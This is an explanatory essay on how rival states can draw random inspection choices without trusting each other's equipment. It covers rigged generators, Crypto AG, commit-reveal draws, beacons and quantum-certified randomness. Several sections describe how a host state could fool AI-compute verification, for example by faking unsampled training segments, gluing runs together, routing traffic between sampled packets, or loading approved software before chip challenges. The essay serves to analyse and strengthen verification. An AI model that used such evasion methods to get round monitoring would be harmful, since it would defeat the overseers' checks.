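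Many treaties let inspectors choose where to go within agreed limits. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, the inspecting side named the base it wanted to see, so it would have gained nothing by rigging a random number generator. Rigging matters only when the treaty requires random selection, which a host may have insisted on because it doesn't want its rival choosing which buildings to inspect.

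If the inspecting party supplies the generator, it could quietly try out seeds before the official draw. Any given site turns up in one selection in 100, so about 100 tries are enough to get it included. Getting three particular sites included takes about 1.4 million tries. Getting five takes about 33 billion, or about nine hours on a computer that tests a million seeds a second. Choosing all ten sites this way would take about 2.6 × 10²³ tries, which is too many to be practical, but a program with a hidden rule could choose all ten without searching.

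The inspecting party can aim one visit in each round and still detect violations almost as well. The other nine visits are still random, so over five rounds the chance of catching a host with 50 violations falls only from 92% to 90%.

The host might notice that the selections were rigged. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 sites hold secrets unrelated to the treaty. In five fair rounds, inspectors would make one visit to these sites on average, with only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. If the inspecting party aimed one visit per round at them, there would be at least five. The host would then have good statistical grounds for a complaint, but it would have to tell the inspecting party which 20 sites hold its secrets. The inspecting party could also reply that the host had picked the 20 after seeing where the inspectors went.

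### A supplier that both sides think is neutral

The two parties might avoid both problems by buying the generator from a company in a neutral country, but an intelligence service could secretly own that company. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it. The BND left the partnership in about 1993, and the CIA owned the company until about 2018.

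The two agencies had the company sell deliberately weakened machines and read what the customers sent with them. At the peak, Crypto AG's machines accounted for at least 40% of the messages that the NSA decrypted by machine and about 90% of the BND's diplomatic reporting. Some customers and employees became suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for about nine months, though he seems to have known nothing about the arrangement. The public got proof only in 2020, when journalists published details from a leaked CIA history.

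The customers had the machines in their own offices and every reason to study them, yet the operation lasted for decades. However, the Soviet Union and China never bought from the company. They were the states most like the parties to a tense arms treaty, and the company's Swiss address didn't persuade them to trust it.

Either party could also secretly own a supplier that appears neutral. If the host owns it, the host can learn in advance which sites will be inspected, and if the inspecting party owns it, that party can steer inspections to the sites it wants. Each party would have to investigate the company's owners as well as its product.

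### An objection can work as a second draw

Even an honest supplier can be suspected of rigging the selection. Over five independent rounds, there is about a 64% chance that inspectors will return to at least one site they have already visited, and the people who run that site may well feel singled out. The supplier can't easily clear itself, because no test can show that nobody holds a secret key.

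This gives the host a way to exploit a generator that works perfectly. Suppose the host can object after the parties announce the sites but before anyone travels, and that every objection leads to a new draw. It accepts selections that miss its violations and objects to the others, claiming they look suspicious. The inspectors then catch it in a given round only if both the first draw and the redraw hit a violation, which lowers the chance from 40% to about 16%. Over five rounds, the chance of catching it falls from 92% to 59%. If the treaty allows only one objection in all five rounds, the chance is 77%.

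A rule that cancels draws from a faulty generator has the same weakness if the host can invoke it after seeing the sites. A host that supplied the generator could plant a small fault, keep quiet about it while the draws suited it, and claim to have just discovered it after an unfavorable one.

The inspecting party gains much less from the same right. If it objects to a draw that leaves out a site it wants to see, a single redraw raises its chance of getting that site from 1% to 2%. It has more to gain from the accusation itself, which it could use as an argument that the host is cheating or as an excuse to leave the treaty.

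### Random checks in proposals for AI agreements

An agreement to limit AI could involve many more random draws than a treaty on chemical plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND-led working paper, suggests randomly sampling training runs, data traffic, chips and the monitoring devices themselves.

A developer training an AI model saves copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals. The inspectors would pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and check whether they get roughly the same result. If a run has 1,000 such segments, 50 of them faked, and the inspectors repeat ten, they have a 40% chance of finding a fake, by the same arithmetic as for the sites. A host that knows which ten segments will be repeated before it hands over the checkpoints can, in principle, do those ten honestly and fake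 the other 990.

Fair sampling is also unlikely to catch some kinds of cheating. In a "gluing" attack, the host joins records from two different training runs, leaving a mismatch at a single point. Ten checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment to catch this attack.

They also propose network taps, devices that record the data passing between the machines in a data centre. Storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds per tap, so each tap would probably keep only a random sample. The tap would then, in effect, contain a selection generator that runs unattended inside the host's building. If the tap kept one packet in 1,000, an undeclared job that sent a million packets would leave about 1,000 of them in the log, and the chance of leaving none would be negligible.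 But if the host could predict which packets the tap would keep, it could send the undeclared packets between those and leave none in the log.

One way to confirm that a chip is still running approved software is to question it at random moments and demand a quick answer. If the host knows when the questions are coming, it can load the approved software just beforehand, much as it could load forged microcode for a single draw.

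An AI training run also uses random numbers, which set the model's initial values and can set the order of the training data. The host must know these numbers to train the model, so foreknowledge, the usual concern, does no harm here. But a host that can choose them freely may be able to fabricate a record of a run that never took place. For this reason, Baker and colleagues want both the initial values and the data order to be verifiably random, although the order can't be random when the model generates its own training data during the run.

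They suggest that all parties use the same design for the monitoring devices. It would be as simple as possible, with open-source plans that both sides have vetted and perhaps developed together. The host would scan the devices for spying equipment, while the inspecting party could use suppliers it trusts and put the devices in enclosures that would reveal tampering.

The AI chips themselves are harder to trust, because a government could get a chip's designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to work together against the inspectors. The inspectors therefore can't use the usual approach of trusting at least one of them.

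Baker and colleagues were somewhat reassured by someone with experience in chip manufacturing, who told them that a change to an existing design would normally leave a paper trail and come to the attention of many people in the company. This offers some protection for an established commercial product, but less for a small chip that a state designs with a back door from the start. Crypto AG also shows that a company can keep such a secret for decades.

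A second group of proposals would put the monitoring next to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", through which all the chip's communication has to pass. The processor could certify, for example, that a model was trained with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also report roughly where the chip is, or stop the chip from working without a valid licence.

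The device is meant to replace a neutral inspector. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie et al., 2025) explains that there may be no organisation that every party would trust with such a close view of its AI work. But the parties then have to trust whoever makes the device. The paper therefore says that the device should be fully open source and open to audit, and that everyone concerned should be able to monitor its supply chain to their own satisfaction.

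A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), mentions Dual EC as one of two US encryption standards in which people have suspected the NSA of planting weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie think careful international review of every design choice would make planting weaknesses much harder, but that very suspicious states might still insist on jointly creating a new design from scratch.

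If the parties can't work together even on that, each bloc could supply its own version of the guarantee processor. Both versions would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This works for calculations with one right answer but not for random numbers, because two sound generators with separate seeds would almost always produce different outputs and lock the device on the first draw. Generators that share a seed would agree, but anyone who learned the seed could predict both. Either bloc could also lock the device at any time by making its own processor give a wrong answer, which gives it another way to reject an unwelcome result.

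Aarne and Petrie also considered a simpler exchange, in which each bloc makes the equipment that guards the other's chips. They think this could work for the enclosure but not for the guarantee processor. A bloc that built the other side's processors could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other side's chips, which would be a greater advantage than steering a few inspections.

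To protect production, they would take one finished device in 1,000 at random and test it thoroughly. If an attacker has slipped n rigged devices into the supply, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

or 63% for 1,000 rigged devices. Testing three in 1,000 would raise this to about 95%. But Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker who wants to steal a powerful model may need to rig only one device, and the chance of picking that one is 0.1%. These figures also assume that the tests recognise a rigged device when they get one.

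They would also send chips to testing laboratories at random and shuffle devices among customers, so that nobody could arrange to buy a whole rigged batch. Each of these steps needs random numbers. If the manufacturer supplies them, it can know which devices will be tested and keep the rigged ones out, and the 63% falls to zero.

### China's complaint about Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export limits on China. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press story, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog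 summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the company had to submit supporting evidence.

Nvidia denied that its chips have any back door that would let someone control them remotely. Its fuller reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Nvidia argued that any secret way into a chip helps hackers. Juniper's experience supports that argument, but a reason not to build a back door can't show that nobody built one.

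The regulator's case was just as indirect. It relied on what Nvidia could do and what American politicians wanted, neither of which is evidence of a fault in the H20. In May 2025, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have mechanisms that detect smuggling. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster's plan would give the Commerce Department six months to write the rules.

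Both sides also had other reasons for what they said. Nvidia wanted to sell hundreds of thousands of H20s, which the US government had blocked in April and allowed again in July. China was trying to build up its own chip industry. By August, officials were advising Chinese companies against the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That was a reasonable precaution for a state that can't inspect a rival's chips, but it could also have been an excuse to buy Chinese ones. An outsider can't tell which it was, and would have the same trouble judging why a host rejected a selection generator.

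Later events have supported part of the regulator's claim. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across different data centres. The company described it as a "customer-installed software agent", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. In March 2026 an industry association to which Nvidia belongs still called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and nothing was in writing. If Foster is right, Nvidia can build the technology, as the Chinese regulator had said, but this doesn't mean that the H20 contains it.

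By then some people in Washington had their own doubts about Nvidia. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) said lawmakers thought new chip controls were more likely to pass after reports that the company's chief executive had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Three such measures were being considered for the annual defence bill.

The dispute also matters for the proposed guarantee processors, which would, among other things, locate chips and disable them. Nvidia accepts optional software that the customer controls, but calls a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". An agreement that had to keep track of a rival's chips couldn't rely on software the rival can remove. It would need something the owner can't switch off, and China has already objected to the possibility of that in a chip from an American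 supplier.

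## How can rival states select inspections without trusting either side's equipment?

Two rival states can each choose a secret number and commit to it, then reveal both numbers and combine them. If either state chose its number at random, the other cannot predict or steer the result, and both can check the arithmetic on their own computers. For a few draws a year, this removes the need for a trusted generator. But some treaties also need machines that run unattended inside the host's buildings, so the parties need ways to check equipment that one of them supplied.

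### Picking one copy to use and another to dismantle

Designers of nuclear detectors have worked on this problem for decades. A detector that confirms whether an object is a warhead takes in secret details of the weapon's design. The host wants to be the last to examine the detector before the measurement, to make sure it can't leak anything, and won't let inspectors open it afterwards. The inspectors also want to be last, in case the host has tampered with it.

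MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, describe a compromise. They worked at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their method has four steps:

1. The host presents several copies of the device, which it says are identical.
2. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement.
3. They pick another at random to take home.
4. At home they take it apart and test it for as long as they like. If it is sound and the copies really were identical, the one in use was sound too.

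Suppose a host supplies ten random number generators for selecting inspections and has rigged some of them. One generator makes the draw, and the inspectors take another home to examine. Assume for now that they always recognise a rigged one.

| Rigged units out of ten | Inspectors take home a rigged unit | Host gets a rigged unit into use and isn't caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 23% |
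| 5 | 50% | 28% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

A single rigged unit has a 90% chance of escaping examination but only a 10% chance of being used to make the draw. The host has its best chance of success if it rigs five units, but even then it is more likely to be caught than to succeed.

If the host rigs all ten units, the inspectors are certain to take a rigged one home, but they will catch the host only if they can recognise the rigging. Comparing images of the chip with the design file won't reveal a back door that is in the design itself, because the two will match. A host confident that its back door won't be found would therefore rig all ten.

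MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection "does not 'solve' the authentication problem" but changes it. Authentication is how the inspecting party satisfies itself that equipment works as declared. Random selection gives inspectors time and privacy for their tests, but they must also be sure that neither unit has changed since they picked it. This is hard when the unit in use stays in the host's building. With AMD's processors, for example, the host could supply ten identical machines and load forged microcode into one after the pick.

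A selection generator is in one respect easier to check than a warhead detector: the host has few secrets to protect, because the generator handles only a list of sites that both parties already have. The inspectors could ask to take home the unit that made the draw, though they would miss any tampering that disappeared when the unit lost power.

The method is also circular, because the inspectors need a random choice to pick the copies. If the host's software made that choice, it could avoid giving them the rigged units. The inspectors can instead throw their own die, which is safe for the host because the host has already checked all ten copies. But if the parties have dice they trust, they could use them to pick the sites. Choosing copies at random is more useful for machines that take measurements, or that make too many choices to settle with dice.

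### Designing the device together

Usually one side builds the equipment and the other tries to check it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes that both sides design the equipment together and keep identical reference copies. The host then checks several finished units for leaks, the inspectors pick one as before, and both sides test it together before using it.

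Under this plan, neither side may include a "black box", a part that the other side doesn't fully understand. In slides for the same talk, MacArthur and colleagues also rule out secret keys. These rules would have excluded a sealed chip that encrypts a counter under a hidden key. They would also have excluded Dual EC, since nobody outside the NSA could explain where Q came from.

The plan assumes that both states want the treaty they negotiated to succeed, and the 2012 paper leaves aside the case in which one doesn't. According to the paper, reciprocity should also discourage a host from taking unfair advantage, since each state is the host on one visit and the inspector on the next. Reciprocity gives less protection if one state has much more to hide than the other.

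By 2012, joint development had been only partly tried, in a US-Russian detector project called AVNG. The paper adds that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities were poorly understood.

### A processor from the 1970s

The parties could also use a chip so old that nobody could have designed it with their treaty in mind. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a warhead detector built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have photographed it, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

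Kütt and Glaser added two circuit boards of their own design, one to power a radiation sensor and one to turn its pulses into numbers. The computer counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups, compares the totals with those from a reference object, and reports only whether they match. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

They tested it on a mock warhead containing weak radioactive sources. The reference object held cobalt-60, and the fake held the same cobalt plus a little caesium-137. In 150 measurements of each, the detector clearly distinguished the two. At the radiation levels expected in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

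The experiment shows that a 1 MHz processor is fast enough for this job. It would also be fast enough to pick inspection sites, since a 6502 should take a few minutes to compute a hash for each of 1,000 sites. It has no noise source, but the parties could roll dice and type in the results as a seed.

Showing that a particular 6502 is genuine is harder. Manufacturers still make the chip, so a host could order a modified batch today. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser still had to work out how to confirm each chip's design, perhaps with X-ray microscopy, or prove its age. The features on a 6502 are more than a hundred times larger than those on the 65 nm chip discussed earlier, which should make imaging easier. Not all of the machine's other parts are old or simple. For example, the power board used a modern commercial module, though Kütt and Glaser say they could replace it with separate parts.

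### Testing with random inputs

Inspectors sometimes bring their own equipment and have to leave it with the host for a safety check. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect whether the host has altered it. "Fuzz" is programmers' slang for random input. Before handing over the device, the inspectors run it with a secret sequence of random settings and record the results. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence and compare the results.

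The team tried this on a gamma-ray detector connected to a small Linux computer and wrote two attacks for it. Both altered a software library that the detector's program used, so checking the program itself would not have revealed them.

The first attack acted only between 2 and 3 pm, when the inspection was due. It duplicated 10% of the gamma rays so that a host could remove a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material undetected. The inspectors' random settings included clock times between 1 and 4 pm. About a third of those times fell in the hour when the attack was active, and 38 of the 100 repeated measurements raised an alarm.

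The second attack adjusted the count whenever it differed from the expected total. Random changes to the detector's voltage and other settings kept triggering this adjustment, and 70 of 100 measurements raised an alarm. But the detector's response also drifted between runs, so the team had to double the alarm threshold. Even then, one measurement on an untampered detector raised a false alarm.

A selection program would be easier to test this way because it has no radiation noise and should give exactly the same sites every time for the same seed, list and date. Testing a thousand random dates, with the clock set to a late enough hour, would have had about a 90% chance of including one on which Eddie Tipton's lottery code could act. Tests like these are much less likely to hit a rarer trigger. If the code acted only when each of 20 particular pairs of sites appeared in a certain order, roughly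 one shuffled list in a million would set it off. Vavrek and colleagues mention a similar weakness in their own test, since testing with caesium would never reveal an attack that acts only on weapons-grade material.

The method also needs a device that is free of tampering for the first run. If the host built a back door into the generator, the back door affects both runs equally, and the two runs match.

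### Dice and a published rule

Election officials in the United States have a similar problem when they check voting machines by recounting a random sample of paper ballots. Some used commercial selection software, which, Hall notes, is very hard to verify. Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill proposed ten-sided dice instead. Throwing three, one each for the hundreds, tens and units, gives a number from 000 to 999. Cordero reports that some officials were wary because dice reminded people of gambling, while others embraced the idea.

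Three dice have 1,000 possible results, one for each site in the example. Ten throws choose ten sites, with about a 4% chance that a repeat will require an extra throw. To choose 169 of the OPCW's 4,278 plants, officials would need four dice and about 400 throws, because they would have to discard more than half the results.

A published formula avoids this work by turning one short set of throws into any number of choices. The parties could agree on the following:

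1. The host freezes its list, in which every site has a reference number.
2. Officials throw dice in public until they have a 20-digit seed.
3. Anyone can compute the SHA-256 hash of the seed followed by each reference number.
4. The inspectors visit the ten sites with the smallest hashes.

Rivest's *A "Sum of Square Roots" (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (2008) proposed a similar rule with a 15-digit seed and a formula based on square roots. Officials now use dice and formulas in real elections. In 2022, staff in Pennsylvania threw ten-sided dice to start the state's first audit to cover all 67 counties (Votebeat, 2022). In Orange County, California, members of the public help throw the dice. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives one resulting seed, 92657835917072365834, and explains how observers can reproduce the sample.

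The seed has to be long. Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, warns that a short seed helps a cheater even when it is truly random. If the parties threw only three ten-sided dice for the seed, the host could list all 1,000 possible selections in advance and put its 50 violations at the sites that come up least often. The chance of detection in one round would fall from 40% to about 19%. A 20-digit seed prevents this because it has too many possible selections for anyone to list.

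A dishonest official can also cheat with dice. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, mentions loaded dice, sleight of hand and glue on one face. Watching the throw doesn't help much, since a skilled conjuror can cheat without being noticed. The paper suggests that each interested person throw five dice ten times in private and bring the 50 digits in a sealed envelope. Officials then open the envelopes in public and hash all the digits together into one seed.

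Fifty fair digits have 166 bits of entropy. Even if a participant's dice are rigged so that each can show only three of its ten numbers, 79 bits remain. The seed is therefore unpredictable as long as one honest participant keeps their digits secret, whatever the others wrote.

### Drawing together

Two states can do the same with numbers instead of envelopes. Each rolls a ten-sided die under a cup, and they lift the cups together. They add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum, so if the host has a 7 and the inspectors have a 5, the result is 2. Even if the host has loaded its die to show 7 every time, all ten results are equally likely as long as the inspectors' die is fair. To control the result, the host would need to know the inspectors' digit before choosing its own.

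Over a distance, hashes can take the place of cups:

1. Each state chooses a random 256-bit number, x for one and y for the other.
2. Each publishes a commitment, which is the SHA-256 hash of its own name and number.
3. After both commitments are public, each state reveals its number and checks that the other's number matches its commitment.
4. They compute x ⊕ y and use it as the seed for the published rule.

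As with the dice, the seed is perfectly random if at least one state's number is, as long as neither state could see the other's number before choosing its own. The commitments are there to enforce this condition, which the malicious RDRAND broke.

This works only if neither state can work out the other's number from its commitment or change its own number after committing. The first condition requires a number with enough entropy that the other state can't find it by trying every possibility. If the inspecting party generated x with Debian's faulty generator, the host could hash all 32,767 candidates, find the one that matches the commitment, and choose a y that gives a draw that suits it.

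The second condition depends on the hash function. If the host could find two numbers with the same hash, it could reveal whichever one suited it. That would cut the chance of detection in one round from 40% to 16%, the same reduction as giving the host a right to object once.

The hash includes names so that the host cannot pass off the inspecting party's commitment as its own. Without them, the host could copy the commitment without knowing the value x inside it, wait for the inspecting party to reveal x, and then reveal x too. The seed would be x ⊕ x, which is all zeros, so the host would know it from the start.

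In a joint draw, neither state needs to examine the other's generator. Each can use a method it trusts, such as dice thrown behind a locked door, and a state that uses a bad generator gives up only its own protection. However, the state that reveals its number last can still refuse to do so once it has worked out the result.

### Public beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. A treaty could require the host to freeze its list on Monday and the parties to use the first number published after noon on Tuesday. Neither state could then spoil the draw by withholding its own number, and anyone could check the selection.

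A beacon's operator, however, may know the number before everyone else or may have chosen it. Some beacons divide the work among several organisations so that no single one controls the result. If they all collude, this doesn't help, and *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) points out that users have no general guarantee that a number is fresh. A rival of the United States would probably not rely on a beacon run by NIST alone, given what happened with Dual EC.

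A newer beacon, CURBy, takes its numbers from quantum physics. The University of Colorado and NIST launched it in 2023. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes how it works. CURBy relies on a Bell test, which can show that a device's answers were not all fixed in advance, even if somebody else built the device.

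In the simplest version, two separate devices each receive one particle from a linked pair. Each device also receives a random setting, 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. The two outputs should match unless both settings are 1, in which case they should differ.

Suppose the devices carry prepared answers, A₀ and A₁ for the first device's two settings and B₀ and B₁ for the second's. To succeed in the first three cases, they need

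A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁ and A₁ = B₀

But then all four answers are equal, so A₁ = B₁ and the fourth case fails. Prepared answers can therefore succeed at most 75% of the time, while devices using linked quantum particles can reach about 85%. If the devices beat 75% over many trials, and neither could learn the other's setting in time, some of their answers must have been unpredictable.

CURBy's two stations are about 110 metres apart. Light takes about 370 nanoseconds to travel between them, and each device answers in about 260. The source only sometimes produces linked pairs of photons, so the experiment uses a more elaborate statistical test and runs 15 million trials in a minute. The trials must yield at least 820 bits of entropy. The university's computers condense these into 512 nearly perfect random bits, using a number from a separate beacon called drand.

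The three participants record every step in hash chains, in which each record includes the hash of the one before. The chains also include each other's hashes, so nobody can change an old record undetected without rewriting all the chains. In its first 40 days, the beacon produced a number in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or about 186 times a day. Each number usually took between 3.5 and 5.5 minutes.

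Kavuri and colleagues list what users still have to assume:

- Signals can't travel faster than light.
- The settings don't depend on the devices under test.
- The measurements of time and distance are accurate.
- The recording equipment is honest and secure.

The settings come from ordinary hardware random number generators, so the experiment needs some randomness to start with. The last assumption is the hardest for a rival state to accept, because someone who reads the numbers over the internet can't tell whether the trials took place. If the laboratory's computers generated fake results that passed the test, the hash chains would protect them just as well. But to predict the beacon's number, a forger would normally also have to know drand's next number. Dividing the work between the laboratory and drand may reassure a distrustful state more than the quantum physics does.

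The beacon also fails occasionally, usually because of software errors. The treaty would need a rule for such failures, because an operator who saw an unwelcome number before anyone else could withhold it and blame an error.

### Random numbers from someone else's quantum computer

Another experiment from 2025 needs no trusted recording equipment at the source. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) obtained random bits over the internet from a 56-qubit Quantinuum quantum computer that they treated as untrusted. The user sends the machine a random circuit, a long list of operations on its qubits. The machine runs the circuit and returns a string of 56 bits. Some strings are more likely than others, and an ordinary computer needs a huge amount of work to find out which.

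The user can take as long as it needs to do that work for a sample of the circuits, but the machine has to answer within seconds. The test score is 2⁵⁶ times the average probability of the checked strings, minus 1. Strings unrelated to the circuits score about 0, and a perfect quantum computer scores about 1. The team collected 30,010 strings at an average of 2.15 seconds each, checked 1,522 of them and measured a score of 0.32, just above the pass mark of 0.3.

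A cheater who wants to know the strings in advance has to calculate them on an ordinary computer. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would need about 100 seconds per circuit. A cheater with four times Frontier's power but only 2.2 seconds per circuit could do only a rough calculation, which would score about 0.09. To pass, the cheater would have to take at least 1,297 of the 30,010 strings from a real quantum computer. On this basis the team certified 71,313 bits of entropy.

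That guarantee depends on how much computing power the cheater has. The experiment certified no randomness against a cheater with six times Frontier's power, given the same limit on the risk of error. A state with a large AI data centre might well have that much power. The analysis also covers only cheaters who use the best simulation methods known at the time. Liu and colleagues say that these limitations rule out immediate practical use.

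Checking the 1,522 circuits also took a lot of computing. On all of Frontier, it would have taken 100 seconds per circuit, or about 42 hours in total, so the team divided the work among four supercomputers.

Later that year, many of the same researchers used a newer machine and gave the cheater much less time. In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), the user sends the circuit layer by layer and holds back the final instruction, which specifies how to measure the result. Without it, a cheater can't usefully start calculating. Once it arrives, the machine answers in 30 milliseconds on average. The score rose to 0.586, and the method works even if the user's own random numbers are imperfect, though it still assumes limits on the cheater's computing power.

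*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues against trusting any such certificate that relies on extrapolating from small quantum circuits to large ones, because a dishonest supplier could fake the small-circuit results. This is less of a problem for the 2025 experiments, which checked full-size circuits directly. But they still rely on the assumption that nobody has a much faster way to fake the answers, which no experiment can prove.

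For a treaty, the larger difficulty is that only the user has reason to trust the test. If the inspecting party sends the circuits and announces the result, the host can't tell whether that party chose the circuits honestly or ran the procedure five times and kept the result it liked best. Yeoh and colleagues propose deriving the circuits from the latest block of a public blockchain and requiring the answers to appear there before a deadline. Everyone then uses the first valid set of answers after an agreed time. Outsiders could check this, but a cheater would have as long to produce answers as the blockchain takes to add a block, which is 12 seconds on Ethereum.

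The checking may come to require less computing power. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) discusses circuits with a planted secret, such as one string that the user has made unusually likely. The user can look for that string without a supercomputer, but the other party can't repeat the check until it learns the secret.

Quantum certification is most useful to someone who has to get random numbers from another party's machine. Two states that can each generate their own by throwing dice don't need to do this.

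### Ten draws a year, or thousands of checks a day

| Method | What a distrustful state still has to trust | Time per draw | What it can check afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy used, another dismantled | Its own examination, and that nobody altered the unit in use | Seconds, after a long examination | The dismantled copy |
| Public dice and a published rule | The dice and the people throwing them | Minutes | Everything after the throw |
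| Joint draw | Its own number and the hash function | Seconds | Both numbers and the selection |
| Ordinary beacon | That its operators aren't cheating together | About a minute | The published records and the selection |
| CURBy's Bell test | The laboratory's clocks, settings and recorders | 3.5 to 5.5 minutes | A record of every step |
| Remote quantum computer | The user's circuits and clock, and a limit on the cheater's computing power | About 18 hours in the first 2025 experiment | The score, with a supercomputer |

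With ten draws a year, speed hardly matters. Two delegations can meet, lift their cups and work out the sites on their own laptops, or exchange commitments from their capitals. A joint draw requires less trust than any other method in the table, and it costs almost nothing. The parties could still use a beacon as a fallback if one side refuses to reveal its number.

Thousands of checks a day need automation, but one joint draw may be enough to select them all. If the inspectors are choosing from things that have already happened, such as a day's records of data-centre traffic, the host can first publish a hash of all the records. The parties then make one joint draw and use the published rule to expand the seed into as many choices as they want, such as the 3,200 challenges that Cankaya and colleagues suggest. The host learns every choice at once, but if it then changed the records, they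 would no longer match the hash.

Checks that have to come as a surprise are harder, because the host must not learn the seed while it is in use. If the inspectors want to question chips at random moments, the parties can change the order of the joint draw:

1. In the morning the inspecting party commits to x and keeps it secret.
2. The host publishes y.
3. The inspecting party's own computer, outside the host's territory, combines the two and uses the result to time the day's questions.
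4. In the evening the inspecting party reveals x, and the host checks that every question came when it should have.

The inspecting party knows the schedule in advance, which is harmless. It can't steer the schedule because it committed to x before seeing y. The host can't predict the questions without x.

A verifiable random function lets the host check each choice immediately. The function uses a secret key to turn any input into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct, which anyone can check without learning the key. The inspecting party would hold the key, and the input would be the hash of the host's latest records. Yeoh and colleagues warn that such a function protects nobody if the key holder cooperates with whoever chooses the input. Two rival states are unlikely to do that. Yeoh and colleagues also warn that someone who controls the input can try several and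 keep the one that gives the best result, so the inspecting party should answer only once for each batch of records.

The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose are the most difficult case because they must select which data to keep within seconds. A tap that made the selection itself would have to store a secret inside the host's building. It could instead hold all the data briefly, until the inspecting party sends a fresh random number that determines which part to keep. This works only on connections slow enough for the number to arrive before the tap's storage is full. The tap would then need no random number generator, but the inspectors would still have to examine copies of the tap to check that it records what passes through.
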